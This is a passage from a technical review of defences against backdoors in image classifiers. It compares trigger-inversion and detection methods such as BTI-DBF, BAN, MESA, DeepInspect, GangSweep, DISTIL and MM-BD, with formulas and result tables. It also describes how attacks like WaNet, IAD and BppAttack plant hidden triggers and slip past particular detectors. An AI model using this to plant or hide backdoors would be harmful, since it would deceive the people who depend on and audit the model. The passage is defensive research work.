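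A mask value of 0.5 assigns half of an activation to each side. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues argue that this soft mask frees them from assuming that each neuron is either wholly benign or wholly part of the backdoor. But the mask still has only one value per activation. If ordinary pictures raise either activation a₁ or activation a₂, and the trigger raises both together, no pair of mask values can separate the trigger's effect from the effects of ordinary pictures.

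### Changing only the remainder

The second step keeps the mask fixed and trains a U-Net G, the trigger generator, to solve

minimise over G:  ‖m·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − m)·(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖,  with ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ.

The generated picture should keep the retained activations unchanged and change the others as much as possible. In the example, raising a₄ from 0.2 to 5 lowers the loss by 4.8, while reducing a₁ from 3 to 0 raises it by 3. Changing one of the other activations in either direction lowers the loss, but ResNet18's activations at this layer cannot be negative. An activation that is near zero on clean pictures can therefore change substantially only by increasing, which is also how a trigger would change it.

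The image limit τ is 0.3 by default. When a generated image exceeds it, the training step only moves the image closer to the original and ignores the activations. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, limits between 0.2 and 0.3 worked best, and tighter or looser limits could do worse.

Neither formula contains a candidate target label, so BTI-DBF runs one search however many classes there are, whereas Neural Cleanse needs ten on CIFAR-10 and 43 on GTSRB. The defender then classifies the generated pictures and takes the most common prediction as the target label. With an all-to-all backdoor, no single label should stand out, but the defender can still use the generator for repair.

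The drawback is that the generator's loss never requires the model to change its prediction. If the head gives almost no weight to some activations, classifying clean pictures does not depend on them, and the generator can lower its loss by changing those instead of the backdoor features. The search also returns a generator when the model is clean, and there are no results for other labels to compare it with. Xu and colleagues designed the method for repair and tested it on backdoored models, so their results do not show how often it would raise a false alarm.

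### Two defences that use the generator

The first defence is unlearning. With the generator fixed, it adjusts the model's weights to minimise

L(M(x), y) + L(M(G(x)), y) + ‖A(x) − A(G(x))‖.

The model is trained to give the true label to both the clean picture and the generated one, and to keep their activations close. If the generated picture activates the backdoor, this training breaks the association between the trigger and the target label.

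One reviewer suggested that an inexact trigger might remove the backdoor more thoroughly than the exact one. If the real trigger is a 3 by 3 yellow square, for example, training on yellow squares of several shapes and sizes might work better than training on the exact square. *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)* answers that the older methods often miss the target label, so there is no assurance that unlearning will work. Both points can be right, because a yellow square of the wrong size probably still activates the backdoor, while a pattern that leads to a different label may be unrelated to it.

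The second defence is input purification, which leaves the model unchanged and cleans every picture before the model sees it. It trains another U-Net, R, to undo what G does. For generated pictures the loss is

L(M(R(G(x))), y) + ‖A(x) − A(R(G(x)))‖ + ‖x − R(G(x))‖,

so the purified picture should get the true label and resemble the original in both activations and pixels. A second loss has the same three terms with x in place of G(x), because R must also leave clean pictures alone. When Xu and colleagues removed this second loss, benign accuracy fell sharply. A defender can also compare the model's label before and after purification and treat a picture as triggered if the two differ.

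Both defences repeat the whole procedure five times. Each round of unlearning changes the model, so the next round learns a new mask and generator from it. For purification, later rounds train G on the activations of R(G(x)) to search for triggers that survive the current purifier. Repetition lowered the attack success rate after unlearning from 21.54% to 1.36% for the patch and from 42.31% to 5.02% for BppAttack. A single inverted trigger apparently covers only some of the inputs that activate these backdoors.

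### How much the separation contributes

Xu and colleagues tested the first step by leaving it out. They set the mask to zero everywhere, so the generator changed all the activations as much as the image limit allowed. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target labels and ran the search five times on each. The table gives the target-label hit rate over these 50 trials. The last four columns show the full method with the network split at different layers.

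| Attack | No separation, last layer | 11th layer | 13th layer | 15th layer | Last layer (17th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 68% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 42% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| WaNet | 24% | 20% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| IAD | 22% | 32% | 8% | 16% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 44% | 26% | 78% | 44% | 98% |

Separating benign features first made the largest difference for WaNet and IAD, where the hit rate rose from little better than chance to 100%. It also reduced the feature distance between generated and real triggered pictures, from 0.41 to 0.15 for WaNet and from 0.13 to 0.03 for IAD. For the blend, the hit rate more than doubled, although the feature distance rose slightly, from 1.53 to 1.79. Separation also mattered for repair, since unlearning without it left BppAttack with an attack success rate of 84.44%.

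The choice of layer matters almost as much. For IAD, the method is close to chance at the 15th layer and perfect at the last, which fits Ahlers and colleagues' finding that IAD's shift becomes consistent only in the last block. Xu and colleagues suggest that networks need more layers to memorise complicated triggers, but that does not explain the results for BppAttack. Its hit rate falls from 78% to 44% between the 13th and 15th layers, then rises to 98%. Ahlers and colleagues found a consistent shift for BppAttack well before the last block, so the low rate at the 15th layer is probably a failure of the search.

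These experiments used 5% of the training set as clean pictures (2,500 on CIFAR-10), while FeatureRE and UNICORN used 100. Performance improved with more pictures but was still promising with 500. A mask with thousands of free values may well need more data than a search for a single patch.

### Can the mask drift to all ones?

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group despite the shared surname, object that the first formula doesn't limit the size of the mask. If every mask value is 1, the head receives all the activations and classifies as well as usual. The remainder is then zero for every picture, so the head can't classify from it. They argue that the search will end with this mask, which doesn't separate any features.

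With an all-ones mask, the head of a ten-class model receives only zeros and gives every class roughly the same score, apart from any constants it adds. Each class gets a probability of about one tenth, and the loss is ln 10, or 2.30. The drift does occur in an example on CIFAR-10, where Xu, Liu and colleagues measured a remainder loss of exactly 2.30 with a mask whose values added up to 8,188.62 out of a possible 8,192.

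However, the remainder's loss can exceed 2.30. Suppose the remainder contains backdoor features strong enough to give the target label a probability of 90% on every clean picture, with the other nine labels sharing the rest equally. The loss is then 4.50 for pictures of the other classes and 0.11 for pictures of the target class, an average of 4.06 when the classes are equally common. A mask that isolates such features would easily beat the all-ones mask.

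This requires the backdoor neurons to be active on clean pictures, which there is little reason to expect, since a backdoor is supposed to do nothing until the trigger appears. Suppose that in the example network every clean picture has a₄ = 0.2 and a value of 3 for its own class. Averaged over the four classes, the mask that drops a₄ scores −1.26 and the all-ones mask scores −1.24. If a₄ is 0 on clean pictures, the two masks score the same, and the formula gives no reason to treat a₄ as suspect. The objection is therefore strongest for backdoors whose neurons are inactive on clean pictures.

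An all-ones mask would ruin the second step. Every change in the activations would then raise the generator's loss, so the best generator would return the picture unchanged.

### The repaired version

Xu, Liu and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the mask:

minimise over m:  L( B(m·A(x)), y ) − L( B((1 − m)·A(x)), y ) + λ|m|.

Without the penalty, the search has no basis for choosing the mask value of a neuron that makes no difference on clean pictures. Keeping such a neuron now increases the penalty without improving the result, so its mask value falls to 0 and it counts as suspect. The experimenters used this formula as the first step of a repaired BTI-DBF and left the second step unchanged.

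The next table shows how the penalty affected the mask in one CIFAR-10 model per attack. It lists mask size as a share of the maximum.

| Attack | Mask size, no penalty | Remainder's loss | Mask size, with penalty | Remainder's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98% | 2.17 | 28% | 0.26 |
| Blend | 99% | 2.22 | 25% | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 94% | 2.39 | 90% | 2.34 |
| IAD | 96% | 2.25 | 96% | 2.25 |
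| BppAttack | 89% | 2.78 | 87% | 2.80 |

Without the penalty, the masks are close to all ones for every attack except BppAttack. BppAttack's remainder has a loss of 2.78, about the same as if it gave a single label a probability of 56% on every clean picture. Its backdoor neurons therefore seem to be active even without the trigger.

In tests on 20 backdoored ResNet18 models per attack, repairing BTI-DBF raised the number detected from 5 to 18 for the patch, from 0 to 20 for the blend, from 7 to 18 for WaNet and from 19 to 20 for IAD. Both versions detected all 20 BppAttack models, and neither flagged any of the 20 clean models.

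The patch and blend results fit the objection well, though the penalty did not produce the separation the first step aims for. With a loss of 0.26 or 0.20, the remainder classifies clean pictures almost as well as the kept part, so it must still contain a lot of ordinary class evidence. The repair probably works because it lets the generator change about three quarters of the activations, including the backdoor features.

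The WaNet result is harder to explain this way, because the penalty barely altered the mask, yet detection rose from 7 to 18 of the 20 models. The mask sizes come from a single model, however, and may not be typical. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the repair helped less with WaNet, raising the number of models detected from 4 to 6 of 10, and for IAD it lowered the number from 9 to 8.

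The strength of the penalty, λ, also has to be chosen carefully. In the paper's example, the mask size hardly changed as λ rose from 0 to 0.7, then fell from 7,898 to 597 between 0.7 and 0.8. At 0.8, the remainder classified clean pictures better than the kept part, with a loss of 0.23 compared with 0.99. Xu, Liu and colleagues use 0.75, in the middle of this drop. A defender can choose λ by watching the mask size, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but would probably have to repeat this for each kind of model.

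Xu, Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between attacks to what they call prominence, meaning that WaNet, IAD and BppAttack leave stronger backdoor features than a patch or a blend. In a later paper, *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), Xu, Liu, Koffas and Picek conjecture that a trigger that changes the pixels less needs more influential features to work. But the share of training pictures that are poisoned also matters. In a separate test with the patch, the remainder's loss was 0.35 with 5% of the pictures poisoned, 2.06 with 10% and 4.27 with 50%. The main experiments poisoned 5% for the patch and the blend, while WaNet and IAD by default put the trigger and target label on about 10%, so some of the apparent difference between trigger types may come from the amount of poisoning.

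### What the original method's defenders could answer

The BTI-DBF paper appeared before the objection, but its experiments provide part of an answer. If the mask had become all ones, the generator would have left the pictures unchanged and the hit rate would have been near 10%. The hit rate was at least 98% for every attack, so the mask must have left at least some of the backdoor features free to change in those runs.

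This may be because the algorithm starts with every mask value at 0, and the gradient that adjusts a value is proportional to the activation it multiplies. A neuron that is silent on all clean pictures gives no gradient, so its mask value stays at 0 and the method treats it as suspect. The tie between the two masks in the example would then be harmless, because the search would never move a₄'s value. This is less reliable for neurons that are only nearly silent, especially with an optimiser such as Adam, which takes steps of similar size whether the gradient is large or small.

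Another possible answer, though a weak one, is that the optimisation is too short to reach all ones. It runs for 20 rounds with a step size of 0.01, so if each round were a single step of about that size, no value would rise above 0.2. But Xu and colleagues' published code uses batches of 128 pictures, which the paper's description of the algorithm leaves out. With 2,500 pictures, that makes about 20 steps per round and 400 in total, enough to take a value from 0 to 1. A mask that stayed below 0.2 would also be close to the all-zero mask, which worked badly in the ablation.

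The two groups also measured different things. The hit rate counts a success whenever the target is the most common label among the generated pictures, even by a slight lead. A detector needs a clear concentration on one label, or it would flag clean models too. A generator that moved a few extra pictures to the target could therefore have a 100% hit rate and still fail at detection. This could reconcile some of the results, though it is hard to see how it would explain all 20 missed blends unless the generator was very weak.

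Later tests give the original method, BTI-DBF, mixed support. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran it on CIFAR-10 and found that it recovered a patch trigger well, but for a blended trigger it returned something very different from the attacker's. Three of them had worked on BTI-DBF, so they had no obvious reason to run it badly. They warn that inversion can return "pseudo-triggers", changes that exploit a model's ordinary weakness to adversarial perturbations. A purifier trained on these may damage benign features and leave the backdoor working. Their alternative does not use inversion.

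*Checkerboard* (2026), which proposes a new clean-label attack, reports that BTI-DBF's generated pictures spread almost evenly over the classes. Unchanged pictures would also spread evenly, so an all-ones mask is one possible cause. The paper attributes the result to the trigger, a faint pattern that covers the whole picture and overlaps with its content. A reviewer of BTI-DBF had raised the same concern about overlap. Xu and colleagues responded by testing a chessboard pattern, and unlearning reduced its attack success rate from 100% to 0%. They argued that a trigger can overlap with the content in the pixels without overlapping in the features. The two patterns and training methods differ, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

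### Activating the backdoor by disturbing the weights

BAN's own detector uses the repaired mask but has no generator. It looks for a change to the network's weights that activates the backdoor, instead of a change to the picture. If a neuron has weights w, a constant b and inputs h, the method replaces its output by

σ( (1 + δ)w·h + (1 + ξ)b ),

where σ is the neuron's non-linear function, and δ and ξ are small numbers chosen separately for each neuron. A 30-step search looks for the values that most increase the classification loss on clean pictures, with a limit of 0.3 on CIFAR-10. A change of 30% may look modest, but it builds up through the network. If four successive layers each strengthen a signal by 30%, it ends up nearly three times as strong.

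This search does not need a target label either. Xu, Liu and colleagues expect a clean model, when disturbed, to spread its errors across all classes. In a backdoored model, they expect the errors to concentrate on the target label, because strengthening the backdoor neurons easily raises the loss by sending pictures of every other class to that label.

The noise alone gave results that varied a lot between runs, probably because each search starts from a random point. BAN therefore also removes the activations that clean pictures need. If A* is the feature extractor with the disturbed weights, the final prediction is

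B( (1 − m)·A*(x) ).

The method flags the model if these predictions concentrate on one label. In a test on a small four-layer network without convolutions, the backdoored version assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean pictures to the target label, while the clean version assigned 419. An even spread across labels would give 500.

BAN does not alter the image, so it does not return an inverted trigger. It can report the target label, but it can't show a defender what the trigger looks like or train a purifier. It repairs the model by fine-tuning it to give the right labels even with the perturbed weights.

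### How well BAN detected backdoors

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared six detectors on CIFAR-10, using three network designs. For each design, they tested 20 clean models and 20 models for each of five attacks. The table shows total results across the three designs.

| Method | Patch and blend detected (of 120) | WaNet, IAD and BppAttack detected (of 180) | False alarms (of 60) | Overall accuracy |
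|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 115 | 43 | 0 | 60.56% |
| TABOR | 115 | 38 | 0 | 59.17% |
| FeatureRE | 94 | 117 | 10 | 72.50% |
| UNICORN | 104 | 139 | 20 | 78.61% |
| Repaired BTI-DBF | 108 | 152 | 9 | 86.39% |
| BAN | 114 | 176 | 0 | 97.22% |

BAN has the best overall accuracy by a wide margin. It raised no false alarms on 60 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. On patches and blends, Neural Cleanse did as well as BAN and better than all three methods that search in feature space or a transformed space. This supports the paper's claim that such methods can overlook backdoors with weaker features.

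The results for FeatureRE and UNICORN are much worse than those in their own papers, and the settings may be partly responsible. With its default settings, UNICORN found a working trigger in every model, including clean ones, which supports the concern that a flexible search can find triggers in clean models. FeatureRE's defaults failed even on patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues changed the limits for both methods, and their changes included raising FeatureRE's limit on the spread of activations from 0.25 to 1.2. It is unsurprising that a fixed limit failed on differently trained networks. But the comparison depends on how well they tuned the competing methods, and BAN also has its own settings, including a noise limit that ranges from 0.3 on CIFAR-10 to 0.1 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

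On that subset, BAN detected all ten WaNet models and all ten IAD models and flagged none of the ten clean ones. The original BTI-DBF detected six WaNet models and all ten IAD models, but it also flagged three clean ones. The repaired version detected nine WaNet models and all ten IAD models and flagged no clean ones.

BAN took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. On the ImageNet subset, BAN took about 19 minutes and BTI-DBF about 97. BAN used 1% of the training images in these tests and BTI-DBF used 5%, so the amount of data may explain most of the difference on ImageNet.

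## The view that a trigger should be modelled as a distribution

BTI-DBF repeats its search five times because a single inverted trigger leaves part of the backdoor working. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) had already attributed failures of this kind to the backdoor responding to a whole set of triggers, of which the attacker's is only one, and argued that a search should return the set. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF differ in where they search for a trigger. How many triggers to recover is a separate choice, so a defender could in principle combine the 2019 approach with any of those methods.

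In one experiment, researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network with a single 3 by 3 patch as the trigger, then ran the same trigger inversion search many times from random starting points. The inverted patches differed widely and together formed a continuous region. Many had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the attacker's own patch. The network had evidently generalised from the one patch in its training data, so unlearning a single inverted patch may leave the attacker's patch working.

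### Why an ordinary GAN cannot learn the triggers

A defender lacks the examples needed to model triggers with a GAN, the obvious tool for modelling a set of images. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random noise into images, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real examples. Here, the real examples would have to be a collection of working triggers. Even the attacker doesn't have one, because he chose a single patch and the training determined which others work.

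The defender can only test candidate patches, by putting each one on clean pictures and measuring how often the network returns the target label. Testing every patch is impossible, because a 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values, and even with ten levels for each value there are 10²⁷ patches.

### A staircase of generators

Qiao and colleagues propose the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), which needs only the test. It sets several ASR thresholds and, for each one, trains a generator to produce patches that score above the threshold and are otherwise as varied as possible.

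Suppose the trigger is a uniform grey patch with shade s, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its ASR rises linearly from 0% at s = 0 to 100% at s = 0.5, then falls linearly to 0% at s = 1. The attacker used s = 0.6, which has an ASR of 80%. An ordinary search maximises ASR, so it returns s = 0.5, a stronger trigger than the attacker's.

The first generator, with a threshold of one third, has to cover the shades from 0.17 to 0.83, and the second, with a threshold of two thirds, has to cover those from 0.33 to 0.67. These ranges have widths 2/3 and 1/3, so if each generator spreads its patches evenly, the densities are 1.5 and 3. Multiplying each density by the width of its range gives 1 across that range, so the two add up to 2 where the ranges overlap and 1 on either side. Dividing by three, because the thresholds are thirds, gives steps of height 2/3 and 1/3, which form a rough staircase under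 the ASR curve. More thresholds make the steps finer, and Qiao and colleagues prove that the staircase approaches the curve if every generator spreads its patches evenly.

Both ranges include the attacker's 0.6. A single generator with a threshold of 0.9 would cover only 0.45 to 0.55 and miss it, while a very low threshold would include many patches that barely work. For repair, covering the attacker's trigger matters more than the exact shape of the staircase, so the experimenters chose thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 by hand and skipped the careful weighting.

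### Measuring how varied the patches are

For a threshold β, the generator G turns noise z into a patch and minimises

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α·Î.

F is the probability that the network assigns to the target label, averaged over clean pictures. It replaces the ASR, which counts labels and so provides no gradient. The first term is zero once a patch passes the threshold. On its own, it would let the generator return the same good patch every time, so the second term rewards variety.

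The natural measure of variety is entropy, which for an even spread over a range of width w is ln w. Entropy is hard to estimate in 27 dimensions, so Î instead estimates the mutual information between the noise and the patch, meaning how much a patch reveals about the noise that produced it. A second network, T, scores pairs of patches and noise, and the estimate is

Î = (mean of T over matching pairs) − ln(mean of eᵀ over shuffled pairs).

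If there are only two noise inputs and their patches differ, T can give matching pairs a score of 0 and mismatched pairs a very negative score. Half of the shuffled pairs match by chance, so the estimate is 0 − ln ½, or about 0.69. If both inputs produce the same patch, T cannot distinguish the pairs and the estimate is at most 0.

Qiao and colleagues equate this quantity with entropy because the noise determines the patch. That step is valid for a finite set of patches. When the noise and patches vary continuously, the true mutual information is infinite whether the patches span a narrow range or a wide one, and the estimate stays finite only because T has a limited ability to distinguish similar patches. The term still encourages variety, but it does not guarantee the even spread that the proof requires.

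With the weight α at 0, the generator returned only a few distinct patches, and with α at 10 it returned many that did not work. The main experiments used 0.1.

### What a set of triggers adds to repair

There are 512 possible 3 by 3 patterns of black and white pixels, or 51 if rotations, reflections and colour inversions of the same pattern are counted once. Qiao and colleagues trained a backdoored ResNet-18 for each of the 51. In every model, the generated patches had an average attack success rate above 94.3% for the true target label and below 5.8% for the other nine labels.

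They then fine-tuned each model to unlearn the generated patches. With a threshold of 0.9, this reduced the ASR of the attacker's patch to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Fine-tuning on the attacker's actual patch, which a real defender could not do, reduced it to 2.4%. Fine-tuning on a single inverted patch worked about as well in some runs, but in the worst one the attacker's patch still had an ASR above 51%.

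One of the models had a checkerboard trigger, and the generated patches included the checkerboard, the same pattern with black and white exchanged, and a series of patterns in between. A single patch can therefore be inadequate, because a trigger recovered by inversion from one end of that series looks nothing like a trigger from the other.

It is less clear that a defender needs a generator to find the others. In the comparison, the experimenters ran ten separate searches for each model but repaired the model with one result at a time. Fine-tuning on all ten together would be a fairer test, especially as the combined version of MESA used only ten generated patches. The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues describes an intermediate method, TopoTrigger, which runs a patch search for several rounds and rewards triggers that differ in shape and colour.

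MESA also starts with more information than most defenders have. It requires the trigger's approximate size, and its experiments used 8,000 clean images, compared with 100 for FeatureRE and UNICORN on the same dataset. Larger patches would need a larger generator, which Qiao and colleagues leave to future work.

### One generator for every label, without clean pictures

*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) also trains a generator to produce a range of triggers, but for a defender who has no clean images. It first makes substitute images by model inversion, which adjusts an input until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence. The experiments used five substitutes per class.

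The generator takes random noise z and a label t, and the method adds its output to a picture, so x' = x + G(z, t). One generator serves all the labels. Its loss has three parts:

- The network should classify x' as t.
- The network's output for x' should resemble its output for a real picture.
- The total size of the change, ‖G(z, t)‖₁, should stay below a limit that the defender chooses.

The suspect network replaces the discriminator and stays fixed during training. This removes the need for example triggers, but nothing in the loss rewards variety. The generator can ignore the noise and return one trigger per label, much as MESA's generator produced only a few patches when α was 0. The training objective therefore does not fully support the paper's claim to learn a probability distribution of triggers.

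DeepInspect compares trigger sizes across labels and flags any label whose trigger is unusually small. In five tests with patch or watermark triggers, it flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. Fine-tuning on the generated triggers, which required no clean images, reduced the attacker's ASR from at least 97.4% to between 7.4% and 9.7%. DeepInspect uses a single generator for all labels, which saves time when there are many. It was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on a face model with 2,622 labels, but slower on a handwritten-digit model with ten.

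Comparing trigger sizes fails when too many labels have a backdoor. In one test, the trigger sent each digit to a label chosen at random from a set. DeepInspect detected the backdoor when the set contained three or five of the ten digits, but not when it contained seven, presumably because most labels then had small triggers.

### The retest on filters, warps and per-image triggers

The DeepInspect paper tested only fixed patterns. In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues ran DeepInspect on the same CIFAR-10 models as their own method.

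| Attack | Backdoors found (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20 | 2 | 95% |
| Nashville filter | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| WaNet | 11 | 2 | 73% |
| IAD | 4 | 2 | 55% |

DeepInspect flagged the filter and IAD models only slightly more often than the clean ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Its WaNet result is better than chance but close to K-arm's, which flagged 9 of the same 20 models with an ordinary patch search. DeepInspect also flagged 4 of 10 WaNet models for handwritten digits and 5 of 10 for road signs.

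These results resemble those of the fixed-patch searches, probably because DeepInspect also generates each pattern without using the image it will be added to. Generating many different patterns does not remove that restriction.

### Generators that receive the picture

Suppose an attacker gives each of 100 pictures its own pattern and trains the network so that each pattern fails on the other 99 pictures. Even if the defender models the distribution of patterns perfectly, a pattern drawn at random will be the right one for a given picture only once in 100 times. The backdoor depends on which pattern goes with which picture, and a generator can learn this only if it receives the picture as input.

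DeepInspect's conditional generator receives the label, which does not help it express a per-image trigger. The U-Nets in FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF can express one because they receive the picture. But they return only one trigger for each picture, which may leave a defender with the problem that Qiao and colleagues set out to solve. A generator that took both the picture and random noise could cover many triggers for each picture.

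In *GangSweep*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020) train a generator that takes a picture x as input, without noise. For each candidate label t, the generator learns to produce a change G(x) that makes the suspect network classify x + G(x) as t, with a penalty on the size of the change. The paper describes this as a GAN, though here too the only discriminator is the suspect network, which stays fixed. The method needs a small set of clean pictures.

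In one digit classifier, the generator made nearly the same pattern for pictures of a 2 and a 6 when the target was the backdoored label, close to the attacker's patch, but very different patterns when the target was a clean label. GangSweep uses this difference in a test called persistence. It adds the pattern made for one picture to other pictures of the same class, and treats the target label as suspicious if the classifier then outputs that label more than 90% of the time.

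This test removes much of the advantage of giving the generator the picture. Judging by Nguyen and Tran's cross-trigger test on CIFAR-10, IAD's own trigger generator would score at most about 12%, because IAD's training makes each pattern fail on other pictures. GangSweep might still detect an IAD model by finding a reusable pattern that the training did not penalise, but a faithful copy of the trigger would fail the test.

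The attacks in the GangSweep experiments did not raise this problem. Zhu and colleagues' "dynamic" trigger is a fixed patch placed at random in one of two corners. GangSweep found the patches in both corners, while Neural Cleanse returned a single pattern somewhere else. After fine-tuning, the ASR was below 1% for triggers of one, two and four patches and for the dynamic trigger.

GangSweep also did better on large or faint fixed triggers. On road signs, it detected a 16-by-16-pixel logo, which Neural Cleanse missed, and a transparent logo that covered the whole image. Its anomaly index fell from 8.47 to 2.10 as the logo became more transparent, so the faintest version barely passed the threshold of 2.

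### What keeps a generator from painting the target class

A generator that receives the picture x can replace it with a, the aeroplane photograph from earlier, which also fools a clean classifier. The generator returns a − x, so x + (a − x) = a for every picture. A generator that does not receive the picture cannot cancel it this way, but it can add an aeroplane strong enough to dominate it.

In MESA, the small size of the patch prevents this. Nine pixels out of 1,024 are too few to depict an aeroplane, and the low ASR for the nine clean labels suggests that they are also too few for most other ways of fooling the classifier. The defender loses this protection if the search has to allow for filters and warps, which change the whole image.

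DeepInspect and GangSweep limit the size of the change instead. A faint aeroplane may still make a clean network misclassify a picture, so both methods also compare labels, on the assumption that the backdoored label will stand out. DeepInspect compares the sizes of the triggers. GangSweep compares how the triggers change the network's class scores, looking for a label towards which the scores shift strongly and similarly for every picture.

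The persistence test alone is a weak safeguard, because an aeroplane painted on one picture will often still work as a trigger when added to another. In a CIFAR-10 model with four patches and a single target label, Zhu and colleagues found that four labels passed the test, three of them false alarms. Comparing the scores then identified the true target label. A loose limit on the image change also risks false alarms, as FeatureRE's extra ones showed.

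### A generator trained in advance on ordinary pictures

Another way to restrain a generator is to start from one that already produces realistic pictures. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. It keeps this network fixed and steers it with the suspect classifier.

For a source class and a candidate target class, each step moves the unfinished picture x in the direction that increases

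ln( p_target(x) / p_source(x) ),

where the two probabilities come from the suspect classifier. The method also adds random noise at every step. An adversarial perturbation often depends on exact pixel values, so noise tends to spoil it, whereas a planted trigger should survive.

The process repeats until the classifier assigns the picture to the target class with high probability, for example 95%. The method then adds this picture to real pictures of the source class and averages p_target − p_source over them. If a backdoored network gives the target an average probability of 0.90 and the source 0.05, the score is 0.85. The method uses the highest score over all pairs of classes to judge whether the model is backdoored. The DISTIL paper calls the method data-free because it can generate the trigger without clean pictures, but it needs some to compute the score.

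Realism is an odd restriction for this purpose because, although it excludes many adversarial perturbations, it allows a photograph of an aeroplane, which also survives a little noise and passes the 95% test. Only the final score can reject the photograph, on the hypothesis that ordinary class features transfer to other pictures less well than a planted trigger does. The supplementary material of *DISTIL* offers some support, with examples from clean models in which the generated pictures look like shapeless noise. But those models classify synthetic traffic signs, so the examples are weak evidence about a classifier of aeroplanes and dogs.

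The next table gives detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 76.4% | 82.9% | 84.0% | 94.9% |
| Blend | 65.2% | 78.2% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| BppAttack | 62.5% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 88.7% |
| WaNet | 63.7% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| IAD | 58.1% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 93.2% |
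| ISSBA | 66.1% | 73.4% | 72.6% | 90.3% |

Across 11 attacks and three datasets, DISTIL was the most accurate of 12 methods in 25 of 33 comparisons. Its accuracy was 81.3% to 90.8% on all-to-all versions of the attacks. However, the older methods did much worse than in earlier tests. Neural Cleanse and K-arm classified about 76% of the models correctly for an ordinary patch, compared with 95% and 100% in the UNICORN experiments. The models may have been harder to classify, or the settings may have been poorly suited to the older methods.

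DISTIL's lead is less consistent on models from the TrojAI competition, whose triggers are polygons and Instagram filters. K-arm did better in three of six rounds (91.3% against 83.1% in the first), and DISTIL did better in the other three (80.4% against 61.7% in the last). The main paper presents DISTIL's figures as accuracy, but the supplementary material labels the same numbers as AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank backdoored models above clean ones and does not depend on a threshold. A method with an AUROC of 80% can have a lower accuracy, so the comparison with K-arm is uncertain.

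The last of those rounds included models with up to 130 classes, and testing every pair of classes took 14.4 hours per model. A faster version took 0.2 hours by pairing each target class only with the source class whose average activations are least similar to its own. The rationale is that a trigger that works on the most distant class must be unusually strong.

DISTIL's detection accuracy of 93.2% on IAD is surprising because the method adds the same pattern to every picture of a source class. By the argument about pairing, such a pattern cannot reproduce IAD's trigger. DISTIL must therefore be detecting some other weakness that training with IAD leaves in the network and that a fixed pattern can exploit. That may be enough for a defender who only wants to know whether to trust the model.

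## The view that detection and repair do not need the trigger

If DISTIL can detect an IAD model without reproducing IAD's trigger, a defender may not need to look for the trigger. Every inversion method assumes something about the trigger's form or effect, and an attacker may evade the search by using a trigger that violates the assumption. Many users only want to know whether a model has a backdoor, or to make the model safe, and neither goal obviously requires knowing the trigger.

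### Searches that find only their own kind of trigger

In *MM-BD*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) propose a detector that assumes no trigger type and compare it with several inversion methods on CIFAR-10. They used 30 clean models and 30 models for each trigger, and counted a detection only if the method identified the right target label. In the table, the single-pixel trigger adds a fixed amount to one pixel, and the blended trigger mixes a small noisy patch into the image.

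| Method | Single pixel (of 30) | BadNets patch (of 30) | Blended patch (of 30) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 11 | 29 | 10 | 13 |
| PT-RED | 30 | 4 | 19 | 7 |
| PT-RED and ABS together | 30 | 29 | 29 | 10 |
| MM-BD | 30 | 30 | 30 | 4 |

Neural Cleanse searches for replaced pixels and does well on the patch, while PT-RED searches for a small addition and does well on the single pixel. Flagging a model when either PT-RED or ABS flags it covers all three triggers, but also flags a third of the clean models. The comparison leaves out FeatureRE and UNICORN, which make much looser assumptions.

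### The maximum margin

For each class c, MM-BD looks for the picture that the model assigns to c most decisively. If g_c(x) is the logit of class c, it solves

maximise over x:  g_c(x) − (the largest logit of any other class).

The search starts from 30 images of random noise, changes their pixels by gradient ascent and keeps the largest margin. It needs no clean images, and its only restriction is that pixel values stay within their normal range.

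The target label should have an unusually large margin because the network overfits to the trigger. Training pictures of birds vary in species, pose and lighting, but the poisoned pictures all share the trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues expect the trigger to produce a very high logit for the target label and low logits for the others.

They also give an argument for a linear classifier. Suppose the correct label of every training picture leads by at least τ. A clean picture from class s then scores at least τ higher for s than for the target t. Once the trigger v is added, it scores at least τ higher for t. The trigger has to make up the deficit and create the lead, so

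g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ.

With τ = 5, for example, the trigger contributes at least 10. But this is a minimum for the target label, and the search compares maximum margins. A clean class could also exceed 10 if the search combined many of its ordinary features in one picture, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, MM-BD sets it aside and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the margins of the other classes. With K classes, the p-value is

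1 − H(r)^(K−1),

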